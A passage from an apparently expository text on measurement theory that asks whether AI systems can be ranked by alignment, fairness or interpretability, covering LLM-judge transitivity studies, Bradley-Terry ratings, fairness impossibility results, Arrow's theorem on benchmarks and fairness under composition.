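*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) reports an early test of this kind. The objects were 20 language models, and the judges were GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, both now outdated. The judges compared the models' answers to about 800 instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model. Each judge saw each pair of answers in both orders, twice per order. The researchers averaged the resulting probabilities and treated an average between 47.5 and 52.5 per cent as a tie.

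The researchers looked closely at four groups of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's verdicts broke transitivity on about 4 to 8 per cent of instructions, most often when all three models were similar in quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21 to 23 per cent. But these figures include inconsistent ties, some of which a semiorder allows. When the researchers removed the band for ties, almost all the remaining violations were cycles, and the rates fell to between 0.25 and 2.9 per cent for GPT-4-Turbo and between 0.25 and 2.0 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Both are far below the 25 per cent expected from coin tosses. GPT-4-Turbo, the better judge, was more decisive but did not produce fewer cycles.

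GPT-3.5-Turbo rarely gave circular preferences, even though swapping the answers changed at least one of its three verdicts on over 96 per cent of instructions. Xu and colleagues suspect that once the effect of position averages out, other fixed biases decide the result, such as a preference for longer answers. Ordering by length is transitive, so a judge can pass the test while ordering the systems by the wrong attribute.

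The order of the answers also explains most of GPT-4-Turbo's transitivity violations. When it compared the three most similar models, its verdicts were intransitive on 68 instructions, and on 67 of these at least one verdict depended on which answer came first.

To compare whole models, Xu and colleagues averaged the results over all instructions, and no cycles remained among the 20 models. A cycle appeared when they used a single call per comparison with the answers in random order: Qwen1.5-72B-Chat beat Yi-34B-Chat, which beat Claude 3 Opus, which beat Qwen1.5-72B-Chat. This cycle looks like noise, since careful averaging removed it.

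Even the averaged results did not give one stable ranking by AlpacaEval's method. The researchers used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, which produced 20 rankings. Only 20 per cent of models kept the same place in all 20, and two rankings agreed on 61 per cent of places on average. The rankings would all have matched under strong stochastic transitivity, so the averaged results satisfy only the weak version. Some of the disagreement is probably due to chance, because two models with nearly equal win rates can easily swap places, and each swap changes two places in the ranking.

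### Tests with newer judges

Several later studies use newer judges, but their figures are hard to compare because they count different things. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) measures, for each document, how often an LLM judge's verdicts form cycles of three. *ELSPR* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the share of answers that belong to some group with inconsistent verdicts, which was 68 per cent for the judge Qwen2.5-Max. A single cycle can put many answers into such a group. The count also includes the pattern of one win and two ties that a semiorder allows.

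*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of a judge's inconsistency are often the ones that matter least for recovering the ranking. This is plausible, since judges are most often inconsistent when comparing systems of similar quality, and a mistake there moves a system by only a place or two. An auditor who needs to separate the best five chatbots from the worst five can tolerate some cycles in the middle of the ranking.

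None of these studies orders AI systems by interpretability, fairness or alignment. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, testing whether five LLMs, including GPT-5.2, can order moral violations. This is relevant to alignment because an LLM that judges how badly other systems behave would need to make such comparisons consistently. The researchers wrote a one-sentence description of a violation of each of seven moral principles, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's physical well-being. The LLM picked the worse violation in each of the 21 pairs. The researchers used six sets of descriptions, each in two presentation orders, which gave 12 tests per LLM and 60 in all.

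In 36 of the 60 tests, the majority verdicts fitted a single order. Only eight tests met a stricter standard, which required the LLM to follow that order with at least 90 per cent probability for every pair. Six of those eight were tests of GPT-5.2. Wasson and colleagues conclude that most of the models lack the structure needed to attribute moral competence to them.

The results look better when compared with chance. Of the more than two million possible sets of verdicts on 21 pairs, only 5,040 fit an order, or about 1 in 400, so 36 passes out of 60 is far more than chance would produce. The 90 per cent standard also tests decisiveness along with transitivity, so a judge who rightly sees two violations as almost equally bad will fail it without being inconsistent.

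More worryingly, swapping the two descriptions in each pair changed the ranking or the failures of transitivity in 26 of 30 cases. In one case, the swap moved physical harm in Grok's ranking from the worst violation to the second least bad. The researchers also ran all the models with reasoning switched off and read each choice from the probabilities of the answer's first word, so models that reason before answering might do better or worse.

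Averaging hid most of this. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 tests, four of the five models produced a transitive order, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged order matched none of the orders in the individual tests, and the researchers call it an artefact. That may be too strong, because an exact match is a demanding test with 5,040 possible orders, and the average of several noisy readings often equals none of them. Averaging is legitimate when the readings differ by chance, but misleading when they differ because the judge is responding to something else, such as position, or because the different descriptions deserve different rankings. An auditor should therefore test for transitivity before averaging as well as after.

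### Why a rating cannot establish an order

Many AI leaderboards turn pairwise verdicts into ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a score θ and assumes that

p(a, b) = 1 / (1 + e^(θ_b − θ_a)).

Elo ratings like those chatbot arenas publish are these scores on a different scale. Luce and Suppes describe an earlier model of the same type, which the psychologist L. L. Thurstone published in 1927. In Thurstone's model, each object makes an impression that varies around a fixed average, and the judge picks the object with the stronger impression. Both models assume, before any data are examined, that every object has a fixed position on one line. The fitting procedure finds the best positions on that line but cannot detect whether such a line exists.

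Suppose a judge compares each pair of three systems equally often and prefers A to B in 90 per cent of cases, B to C in 60 per cent and C to A in 60 per cent. These preferences form a cycle, but a Bradley-Terry fit still produces a ranking. With the average rating set at 1000, A gets about 1072, C gets 1000 and B gets 928.

| Comparison | Observed win rate | Win rate the ratings predict |
|---|---|---|
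| A against B | 90% | 70% |
| B against C | 60% | 40% |
| C against A | 60% | 40% |

From the ratings alone, a reader would expect A to beat C, but A usually loses to C. If all three win rates had been 70 per cent, all three systems would have had equal ratings, and the cycle would have looked like a three-way tie. The table shows the problem because each observed rate is 20 points above the prediction, in the same direction all the way round the cycle. *HodgeRank*, one of the methods that *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) discusses, separates the results for any number of systems into a part that a single ranking explains and a cyclic remainder.

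Bradley-Terry also requires more than an order. If the odds are 2 to 1 that A beats B and 3 to 1 that B beats C, they must be 6 to 1 that A beats C. In the study by Xu and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo was level with GPT-4o, which beat Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time. GPT-4-Turbo should then also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68 per cent of the time, but the actual figure was 72. Ratings can summarise results well when most discrepancies are this small, but readers can check this only if the publisher reports the pairwise results alongside the ratings.

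Xu and colleagues recommend comparing every model with every other and then fitting Bradley-Terry scores, which removes the dependence on one baseline. With a correction for answer length, this raised the correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 95.0 to 96.4 per cent. However, a close match between two rankings does not show that the verdicts behind either were transitive.

### A faulty judge or an attribute without an order

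One way to examine the judge is to test it on an attribute that certainly has an order. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) did this with seven LLMs in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*. They asked the models which of two US cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. They also asked which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit. Each task had 50 items, and the researchers varied the wording and presentation order.

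The LLMs violated strong stochastic transitivity even on the factual questions, and even when the researchers held wording and presentation order fixed. Cities do have an order by population, so the violations on those questions must come from the model judging them. Chawla and colleagues measured how far win rates fell short of the strong requirement, on average, beyond what noise would explain. This excess varied widely between models. For OLMo 3 7B, it was 6.3 percentage points on cities and 9.2 on the car dilemmas, so the model's inconsistency about the dilemmas is weak evidence about whether they have an order. For Qwen 3.6 35B, it was 0.02 points on cities and 8.6 on the dilemmas. Qwen can judge consistently when comparing cities, so something about the dilemmas is probably responsible for its violations there.

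The excess could just be due to the difficulty of the question. Gemma 3 12B had an excess of 2.4 points on cities but 4.1 on half-lives, which are less familiar but have just as definite an order. The most informative control is therefore a question with a known order that is about as hard for the judge as the question being tested.

Another check is whether inconsistencies shrink as the judge improves, as they do with better balances. The evidence so far is mixed. When Xu and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo reason step by step before choosing between similar models, its verdicts depended less on position, but the number of instructions with cycles rose from 23 to 47. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) found that such reasoning makes an LLM's verdicts less spread out, which may explain the increase. A judge that would have been unsure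 may instead commit to a definite answer on each of three close pairs, and those answers may form a cycle.

Training a judge to be consistent also doesn't settle whether AI systems can be put in order. Yu and colleagues removed the inconsistent verdicts from a judge's training data. This cut the share of answers in inconsistent groups from 64 to 51 per cent, but the judge's agreement with human judges rose by only 0.6 percentage points.

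The way an auditor combines verdicts can also create cycles, even when no individual verdict is wrong. Suppose a judge scores three replies from each system on a scale from 1 to 9. System A gets 2, 4 and 9, system B gets 1, 6 and 8, and system C gets 3, 5 and 7. If the auditor picks one reply from each system at random, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with probability 5/9. Wang and colleagues point out that comparing scores by how often one beats the other can produce such cycles. Comparing averages gives no cycle, since all three systems average 5. The auditor has to decide which comparison matches the intended meaning of "more aligned".

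Combining several people's rankings can produce the same effect. If one auditor ranks three systems A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A and a third C, A, B, a majority prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, even though each auditor is consistent. The attribute then has three orders, one for each auditor's understanding of it. *Contextual Relevance and Adaptive Sampling for LLM-Based Document Reranking* (2025) gives a similar explanation for inconsistent relevance judgments in document search, namely that a document can be relevant to a query in several valid ways.

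Chawla and colleagues propose that a single LLM may also switch between several orders. They fitted a model with up to five Bradley-Terry rankings, and it often predicted unseen comparisons better than a single ranking did. When they applied the model to human votes on the car dilemmas, about 59 per cent of the votes fitted an order that protects children and pregnant women, and 26 per cent fitted one that protects law-abiding people of high status, such as doctors. In a case like this, asking a narrower question, such as one only about vulnerability, might restore a single order.

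But several fitted orders do not prove that an attribute has several meanings. The same method found multiple orders for city populations. In two of the orders for DeepSeek-R1 14B, Denver came third of the 50 cities, and in the most common one it came 41st. Cities have only one correct order by population, so these different placements reflect confusion about Denver. Different meanings are a more convincing explanation when people can state and defend the rival orders, as with the car dilemmas.

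### Which statements the result permits

An auditor can say that one system is "more" aligned than another if the verdicts are transitive apart from noise and the judge has passed a test on a comparable question with a known order. This claim is limited to the definition, judge and requests used in the test. The order alone does not show how much more aligned the system is, because any increasing set of numbers would represent it equally well. If the Bradley-Terry model also predicts the pairwise results well, the difference between two systems' ratings shows how much more often the judge will prefer one to the other. However, equal differences in rating need not be equal differences in alignment, and "twice as aligned" has no meaning on this scale because its zero is arbitrary.

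If only ties fail to be transitive, we can still call one system "detectably more aligned" than another whenever the judge can tell the two apart. A chain of ties does not justify calling systems "equally aligned", because the two at its ends may be far apart. If weak stochastic transitivity holds but strong stochastic transitivity fails, the claim that one system is "more aligned" than another should rest on direct comparisons between them, not on their scores against a common baseline.

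If a cycle persists after repeated comparisons, swapped positions and a better judge, the systems in it cannot be ranked, at least until someone narrows the definition of the property being compared. Comparisons with systems outside the cycle may still be sound. If A, B and C form a cycle but each reliably beats D, an auditor can say that D is the worst of the four but not which is the best.

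## When several criteria must be combined into one score

Systems can be easy to order on each criterion and still have no clear order overall. Suppose an auditor scores the interpretability of two systems from 0 to 100 on each of two criteria: how well people can predict a system's outputs after reading its explanations, and how much of its internal computation researchers have traced. System A gets 80 and 20, while system B gets 45 and 45, so each is better on one criterion.

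One system dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Dominance gives a partial order, which is transitive but not complete. A and B would both dominate a third system with scores of 40 and 10, because both beat it on each criterion, but neither dominates the other. This is different from a tie. If A and B were tied, raising A's scores to 81 and 21 would put A ahead, but A would still not dominate B.

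Dominance ranks a smaller share of pairs as the number of criteria grows. If the criteria were unrelated, it would rank half of all pairs when there are two criteria, but only one pair in 16 when there are five. The share is larger when the criteria tend to rise together, and smaller when improving one makes another worse.

### Why fairness criteria conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica studied COMPAS, a tool US courts use to score how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that defendants rated high risk were about equally likely to reoffend whether they were Black or white.

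Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed how both findings can be true. Her argument uses four numbers for each group:

- p, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people rated high risk who reoffend.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of people who do not reoffend but whom the tool rates high risk.
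- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of people who reoffend but whom the tool rates low risk.

For any tool that sorts people into high and low risk,

FPR = p/(1−p) · (1−PPV)/PPV · (1−FNR).

This follows from counting. The tool correctly rates a share p(1−FNR) of the group as high risk. For each person it correctly rates high risk, it wrongly rates (1−PPV)/PPV others high risk. Multiplying the two gives the false positives as a share of the whole group, and dividing by 1−p gives them as a share of those who do not reoffend.

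Suppose the PPV is 0.8 and the FNR is 0.2 in two groups of 1,000 people, but the base rates are 0.5 and 0.2.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 400 | 160 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Of these, rated high risk | 100 | 40 |
| False positive rate | 0.20 | 0.05 |

In both groups, four out of five people with a high-risk rating reoffend. But someone who will not reoffend is four times as likely to get that rating in group 1 as in group 2. Removing this difference requires changing the positive predictive value (PPV) or the false negative rate (FNR) in at least one group.

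In the COMPAS data, 51 per cent of Black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants reoffended. If the positive predictive value and false negative rate had been the same for both groups, the difference in base rates alone would have made the false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Black defendants also had a lower false negative rate, which widened the gap.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that estimate probabilities. The first of their three conditions, calibration, requires that in each group 30 per cent of the people with a score of 0.3 reoffend, and likewise for every other score. The second requires that people who reoffend have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for people who do not reoffend. A score can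 meet all three only if both groups reoffend at the same rate or the predictions are perfect.

A short calculation shows why. Let s₁ be the average score of people who reoffend and s₀ the average score of those who do not, in both groups. In a group with base rate p, the overall average score is p·s₁ + (1−p)·s₀, and calibration makes this equal to p. If the equation holds for two different values of p, s₁ must be 1 and s₀ must be 0, which is perfect prediction. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

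Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, go further and prove that no finite checklist of criteria can certify fairness. If the data for two groups differ at all, some comparison will reveal the difference, no matter how many others come out equal. But the remaining difference may be one that nobody considers unfair. They also show that each well-chosen criterion reduces the largest difference that could remain, so a longer checklist still helps.

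### How one criterion can reverse another's ranking

A score can look more or less fair depending on where its users set the threshold for a high rating. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example with a calibrated score and base rates of 50 per cent in group A and 30 per cent in group B. With a threshold of 0.5 for both groups, the false positive rate is 26.7 per cent in group A and 9.3 per cent in group B. Lowering group B's threshold to 0.3 raises its false positive rate to 26.9 per cent. By Chouldechova's equation, the lower threshold also reduces group B's positive predictive value from 68.5 to about 54 per cent.

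| Gap between the groups, in percentage points | Same threshold | Separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 17.4 | 0.2 |
| False negative rate | 24.4 | 1.6 |
| Positive predictive value | 4.6 | about 19 |

An auditor who compares error rates will call the separate thresholds fairer, while one who compares positive predictive values will prefer a single threshold, so neither option dominates the other.

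The ranking of different kinds of model can also depend on the fairness metric. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) compares four classifiers on US mortgage data. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, did best on a new metric for how errors are spread across groups, but less well on conventional fairness metrics.

Some reports of disagreement between metrics are unconvincing. *When Fairness Metrics Disagree* (Alsayed, 2026) reports strong disagreement for two face recognition models, but it groups people by the first letter of their names, and in its main example accuracy, false positives and false negatives all rank the four groups in the same order.

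One way to resolve the conflict is to argue that some criteria are not part of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues this about equal false positive rates, and *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) gives a reason. A group's false positive rate can fall because the predictions for it got worse, or because the number of people in it who do not reoffend grew. If police arrested another 500 people from group 1 who would not reoffend, and the tool rated them all low risk, the group's rate would halve to 10 per cent, even though the same 100 people would still be wrongly rated high risk.

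Chouldechova's paper gives a reason to keep the criterion. If a high-risk rating adds ten months to a sentence, people who will not reoffend serve an average of two extra months in group 1 and half an extra month in group 2. That difference matters to the people serving the sentences, whatever causes it. So an auditor who drops the criterion has to defend a view about what fairness is, and cannot present the choice as technical.

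### What an average assumes

An average always produces a ranking, but the ranking may depend on the type of average and on the units. The arithmetic mean of two scores is half their sum, and the geometric mean is the square root of their product. The table shows both means for the two systems scored for interpretability, A (80 and 20) and B (45 and 45).

| Scores and type of mean | A | B | Higher |
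|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores, arithmetic | 50 | 45 | A |
| Original scores, geometric | 40 | 45 | B |
| Second score doubled, arithmetic | 60 | 67.5 | B |
| Second score doubled, geometric | 56.6 | 63.6 | B |
| 20 added to second score, arithmetic | 60 | 55 | A |
| 20 added to second score, geometric | 56.6 | 54.1 | A |

Doubling the second score only changes its unit, like switching from metres to half-metres, but it reverses the arithmetic ranking because it has the same effect as doubling the second criterion's weight. Saying that two criteria "count equally" therefore means nothing until someone specifies how many points on one are worth a point on the other. A change of unit doesn't affect the geometric ranking, because it multiplies both systems' geometric means by the same factor. However, moving the zero of the second scale by 20 points reverses the geometric ranking but not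 the arithmetic one.

Comparing arithmetic means makes sense if every criterion has at least an interval scale and someone has fixed the exchange rate between their units. The zeros can be arbitrary. Comparing geometric means requires no exchange rate, but every criterion must have a ratio scale with positive values. The geometric mean also assumes a different trade-off, in which doubling one score makes up for halving another.

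As with AILuminate's grades, neither mean is suitable for ordinal criteria. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) gives interpretability as an example of such a criterion. If several criteria share one set of grades, so that "Good" means the same on each, an auditor can still compare each system's worst grade.

Rescaling each criterion so that its lowest score becomes 0 and its highest becomes 100 gives the criteria a common range, but it makes the result depend on which systems are compared. With only A and B, A's rescaled scores are 100 and 0 and B's are 0 and 100, so their means tie. Adding a system with original scores of 45 and 0 puts A ahead, with a mean of about 72 against B's 50. Adding one with original scores of 0 and 45 instead puts B ahead, with a mean of about 78 against A's 50. B dominates both added systems, so neither could come first, but which one is included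 decides whether A or B does.

### Merging rankings instead of scores

An auditor could avoid the problem of units by using only each system's rank on each criterion. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this approach has limits of its own. Arrow's theorem is about combining voters' preferences, but it also applies when criteria take the place of voters. If there are at least three systems and two criteria, no rule for merging the rankings can meet all of these conditions:

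- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- It always produces a complete and transitive order.
- If A ranks above B on every criterion, A ranks above B overall.
- The overall order of A and B depends only on how they compare with each other on each criterion, not on any third system.
- No single criterion always decides the result.

Gordienko and colleagues looked for these problems in HELM MMLU, a benchmark that records metrics including accuracy, speed and output length for 23 language models on 57 subjects. On the formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Ranking the models by a majority of these metrics therefore produces a cycle, as can happen when combining the rankings of three auditors who are each consistent. These models are now old, but newer ones can produce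 the same kind of cycle.

The researchers searched many combinations of models and metrics and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. But the majority order was transitive in about 94 per cent of nearly 200,000 combinations of subject, models and metrics, compared with 67 per cent for random rankings.

Averaging each model's ranks never produces a cycle, but it lets a third model affect the order of two others. In a comparison of 15 models on world history, Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5. Adding Llama-2, which was less accurate than all 15, put GPT-3.5 above Claude 3 Opus. Llama-2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so of the two, only Claude 3 Opus dropped a place on speed. Gordienko and colleagues found such reversals in 44 subjects.

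The winner can also depend on the rule used to combine rankings. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example in which 23 people rank three options. The Borda count, which awards points for each place, puts C first. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which gives priority to the largest head-to-head wins, elects B.

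Arrow's theorem assumes a rule that must work for every possible combination of rankings, but real criteria may never produce the difficult ones. Gordienko and colleagues identify three patterns that guarantee a transitive majority order, two of them only when the number of metrics is odd. The first is single-peakedness, in which the models can be arranged in a single line so that, on each metric, results get worse with distance from the best model in either direction. In the second, any set of models can be split into two groups so that each metric ranks one whole group above the other, though metrics may differ on which group is higher. In the third, any two metrics disagree about at most one pair of models.

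When the researchers used only accuracy metrics, single-peakedness held in all 57 subjects for 99 per cent of the combinations of models and metrics. When they included speed or length, it did so for 33 per cent. So criteria are easiest to merge when they are nearly the same, which is also when merging is least needed. With two accuracy metrics and one for speed or length, the majority order was almost always transitive, but largely because the two accuracy metrics usually agreed and so decided the result. Majority voting therefore also weights the criteria, according to how many metrics of each kind the benchmark includes.

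If a full ranking is impossible, Gordienko and colleagues suggest looking for one model that beats every other on a majority of metrics. If there is none, they shortlist the smallest group of models in which each member beats every model outside the group. Of 80 datasets from OpenML, another benchmark collection, 40 gave a full ranking, 21 gave only a winner, 18 gave a shortlist and one gave nothing useful.

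### Criteria with different types of scale

Arrow's theorem covers rules that use only rankings. A weighted sum of scores avoids it, but only if the criteria have meaningful differences and comparable units. A fairness audit would not meet this condition if it combined a gap in error rates, which has a ratio scale, with a panel's ordinal grade for how well the company handles appeals, because differences between ordinal grades are not meaningful.

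*Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types* (Hedden and Nebel, 2024) discusses a theorem, based on work by Anna Khmelnitskaya, about combining criteria measured on different types of scale. Suppose the criteria fall into at least two groups, each with an ordinal, interval or ratio scale, and that no one can compare amounts across groups. Suppose also that changing the numbers in ways the scales permit never changes the overall order, and that tiny changes in scores cannot overturn a clear verdict. Then, under conditions otherwise similar to Arrow's, the overall order must depend on only one group of criteria.

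The trouble comes from the permitted changes of scale. Suppose A has the smaller gap in error rates and B has the better grade for appeals. Because the grades are only ordinal, an auditor can renumber them to make B's lead as large or as small as they like. If the verdict must stay the same however the grades are renumbered, the size of B's lead cannot matter. Either the slightest lead on one criterion outweighs any lead on the other, or one of the criteria has no influence.

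The theorem allows scores to be any number, positive or negative. If instead every criterion has a ratio scale and only positive values, the geometric mean meets the other conditions without letting one criterion determine the result. This exception does not help with the appeals grade.

Some rankings give one criterion absolute priority, like a medal table in which no number of silvers outweighs a gold. A regulator might similarly rank systems by their rate of catastrophic failures and use other criteria only to break ties. Hedden and Nebel find such priority implausible for many concepts, because the smallest difference on the main criterion outweighs any difference on the others. Ignoring small differences avoids this but can produce cycles. Suppose three systems score (10, 1), (6, 2) and (2, 3) on two criteria, and the second criterion decides whenever the first scores are within 5 points.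 The second system then beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third.

Hedden and Nebel's own solution is to reject the requirement that permitted changes of scale never affect the order. They point out that every number can double either because someone halved the unit or because every object became twice as long. A change of unit should not affect the order, but a real change might, and the bare numbers are the same in both cases. A rule that works with actual amounts, such as 5 kilograms instead of the number 5, can give them fixed weights without the order changing when someone switches to pounds.

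This removes the proof that an overall comparison is impossible, but it does not determine the weights, and Hedden and Nebel do not claim that it does. An auditor would still have to decide, for example, how large a reduction in the error gap is worth one grade on appeals.

### Choosing weights or doing without them

The most direct approach is to choose weights and publish them with the units, so that readers can check how much the result depends on them. In the interpretability example, A has the higher weighted arithmetic mean whenever predicting outputs gets more than about 42 per cent of the weight. If everyone thinks it deserves between 45 and 70 per cent, they can agree that A is ahead without agreeing on an exact figure. If their views range from 30 to 70 per cent, that range does not settle which is ahead.

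D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, think that many unsettled comparisons are cases of vagueness. Suppose Bill has strong muscles and bones but a mediocre heart, and Suzy has slightly weaker muscles and bones. If her heart is much healthier than his, she is healthier overall, and if it is less healthy, she is not. There is no clear cut-off between these cases. They are inclined to say that one person is always at least as healthy as the other, although it may be indeterminate which. Philosophers who reject this claim, known as completeness, say that in such cases neither is. An auditor can follow the same rule on either view, ranking one system above another only if it scores higher under every reasonable set of weights.

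A stricter policy is to report only dominance. *Partial Rankings of Optimizers* (2024) uses partial orders to compare optimisation algorithms, because most benchmarks produce a single total ranking despite Arrow's theorem. This policy leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B.

Even dominance assumes that more is always better on each criterion. Hedden and Muñoz (2023) note that philosophers have attacked principles of this kind. Longer explanations, for example, may make a system easier to understand up to a point and harder after that. Hedden and Nebel suggest redefining such a criterion as closeness to the ideal amount, which restores the principle but requires someone to identify the ideal.

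Auditors can also publish a profile, with a separate result for each criterion and no total. AILuminate does part of this by grading chatbots on each hazard as well as overall. A profile lets a hospital and a bank apply different weights to the same results, and it shows any very poor score that a good average would hide. But a buyer who must pick one system still has to weigh the criteria, perhaps with less expertise than the auditor and without writing the weights down.

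### Which statements the result permits

If one system dominates another on an agreed list of criteria, an auditor can call it "more" interpretable, fair or aligned without choosing any weights. This works even if every criterion is only ordinal, as long as more of each is better. If neither system dominates, "more" needs a qualification such as "on these weights" or "on every set of weights in this range". For example, one classifier can be fairer than another by false positive rates but less fair by predictive value. If both criteria count, the data don't determine which classifier is fairer overall.

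Claims about "how much more" require interval scales and a stated exchange rate between units. With equal weights, A's lead of 5 points on the arithmetic mean is equivalent to a lead of 10 points on either criterion alone. Claims of "twice as much" also require a true zero on every criterion, and the ratio will still change with the exchange rate.

The geometric mean does not need an exchange rate, but it does not establish "twice as much" either. B's geometric mean is about 1.13 times A's, while the product of B's scores is about 1.27 times the product of A's. Both methods rank the systems in the same order. As with density, nothing about the systems determines which power of the product to use.

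## Testing whether an attribute adds when systems are combined

Merging criteria gives one system a single score, but engineers also combine whole systems, which AI researchers call composition. For example, several classifiers compete for one advertising slot, hundreds of decision trees vote on a loan, or a dozen copies of a language model work as a team in different roles. If fairness or alignment added up like the lengths of rods laid end to end, an auditor could test the parts once and then calculate the score of any system built from them.

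The auditor specifies a way of combining systems precisely enough for someone else to repeat it, then scores the parts separately and the combined system directly. If the combined system's score is not the sum of the parts' scores, the scores may only need rescaling, as speeds do in relativity. Rescaling cannot fix two other failures. Parts with the same values may not always produce a whole with the same value, and joining the same system to each of two others may reverse their ranking, which violates monotonicity.

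### Energy and computing work

Electricity use passes this test. If a company runs two training jobs in separate buildings and the meters read 2 and 1 gigawatt-hours, a meter on the line that feeds both buildings will read 3, apart from small losses in the cables. Replacing either job with one that uses more electricity always raises the total, and enough repeats of a small job will use more than any large one. The company could even measure electricity use in repeats of one standard job instead of gigawatt-hours, much as people can weigh things with identical weights.

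The total still depends on how the company combines the jobs. Suppose a server draws 300 watts when idle and 200 more for each small job. Two one-hour jobs use 1,000 watt-hours if they run one after the other, but only 700 if they run side by side, because they share the idle power. That 30 per cent shortfall is far larger than the mass defect, but an engineer who knows the idle draw can predict it exactly. It disappears if the company counts idle power separately and attributes to each job only the 200 watts it adds.

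Computing work, counted in arithmetic operations, adds without this complication. AI agents may perform more operations in a team than alone, because each has to read the others' messages, but the team's total is always the sum of its members' operations. Training time adds when jobs run in sequence, but two jobs run in parallel take only as long as the longer one.

### Fair classifiers in an unfair system

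Fairness does not behave like this. Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, work with a definition called individual fairness. For each task, such as advertising a job, it assumes a distance D(u, v) between 0 and 1 that states how different two people are for the purposes of that task. A classifier that accepts u with probability p_u and v with probability p_v is fair if, for every pair of people,

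|p_u − p_v| ≤ D(u, v).

Two people who are equally qualified for a job, for instance, must have the same chance of seeing the ad for it.

Suppose a website has one advertising slot and two advertisers, one offering a job and the other selling household goods. Ana and Ben are equally qualified for the job, and the job classifier picks each of them with probability 0.8. The household classifier picks Ana with probability 0.5 and Ben with probability 0.9, which is also fair because Ben is much more interested in household goods. But the household advertiser pays more, so its ad appears whenever both classifiers pick the same person. Ana sees the job ad only if the household classifier does not pick her and the job classifier does, which has probability (1 − 0.5) × 0.8 = 0.40. For Ben, the probability is (1 − 0.9) × 0.8 = 0.08. Ana is therefore five times as likely as Ben to see the job ad, although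 they are equally qualified.

The proof of Dwork and Ilvento's Theorem 1 generalises this calculation. If the task with priority accepts a person with probability p, and the competing task would accept them with probability p′, the person gets the competing task's outcome with probability (1 − p)p′. Two people who are identical for the competing task have the same p′, but if their values of p differ, so do their chances of getting its outcome. A similar argument works when the two people differ slightly. If a gap of 0.1 were permissible for the job and its classifier picked Ana with probability 0.8 and Ben with 0.7, the combined probabilities would be 0.40 and 0.07, a gap of 0.33. The theorem shows that for any two tasks whose distances are not all 0 or 1, and any rule the website uses to choose between competing ads, some pair of classifiers is fair separately but unfair when combined.

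A theorem of this kind shows only that bad combinations exist. Dwork and Ilvento expect them to be common in practice, and cite a field study by Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker of ads for science and technology careers. The advertiser meant the ads to be gender-neutral, but they reached men and women unevenly because of high demand for the attention of certain groups.

An unfair classifier can also produce a fair system. The job classifier runs for Ana half the time, because the household ad takes the slot the other half, but it runs for Ben only a tenth of the time. The job advertiser could compensate by ignoring Ana four out of five times she is available. This lowers her probability of being shown the job ad from 0.80 to 0.16 when the job classifier runs alone.

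| Job classifier | Ana and Ben, running alone | Gap | Ana and Ben, when the household ad has priority | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0 | 0.40 and 0.08 | 0.32 |
| Adjusted | 0.16 and 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.08 and 0.08 | 0 |

A non-negative unfairness score that is zero for fair systems and positive for unfair ones cannot be additive here. In the first row, two zeros would have to add up to a positive number, and in the second, zero plus a positive number would have to equal zero.

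Rescaling cannot make fairness additive, because monotonicity also fails. The adjusted job classifier is less fair than the original when each runs alone, but fairer when the website adds the same household classifier to both. The order of the hat and the left shoe reversed in the same way.

Combined systems can also differ in fairness when their parts are equally fair. A household classifier that picked Ana and Ben with probability 0.7 each would be just as fair as the one in the example, but the job ad would then reach each of them with probability 0.24, and the combined system would be fair. The order of priority also matters. If the job ad goes first, it reaches each person with probability 0.8. The household ad then reaches Ana with probability 0.10 and Ben with probability 0.18, a difference well within what their different interests permit.

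### Other ways of combining decisions

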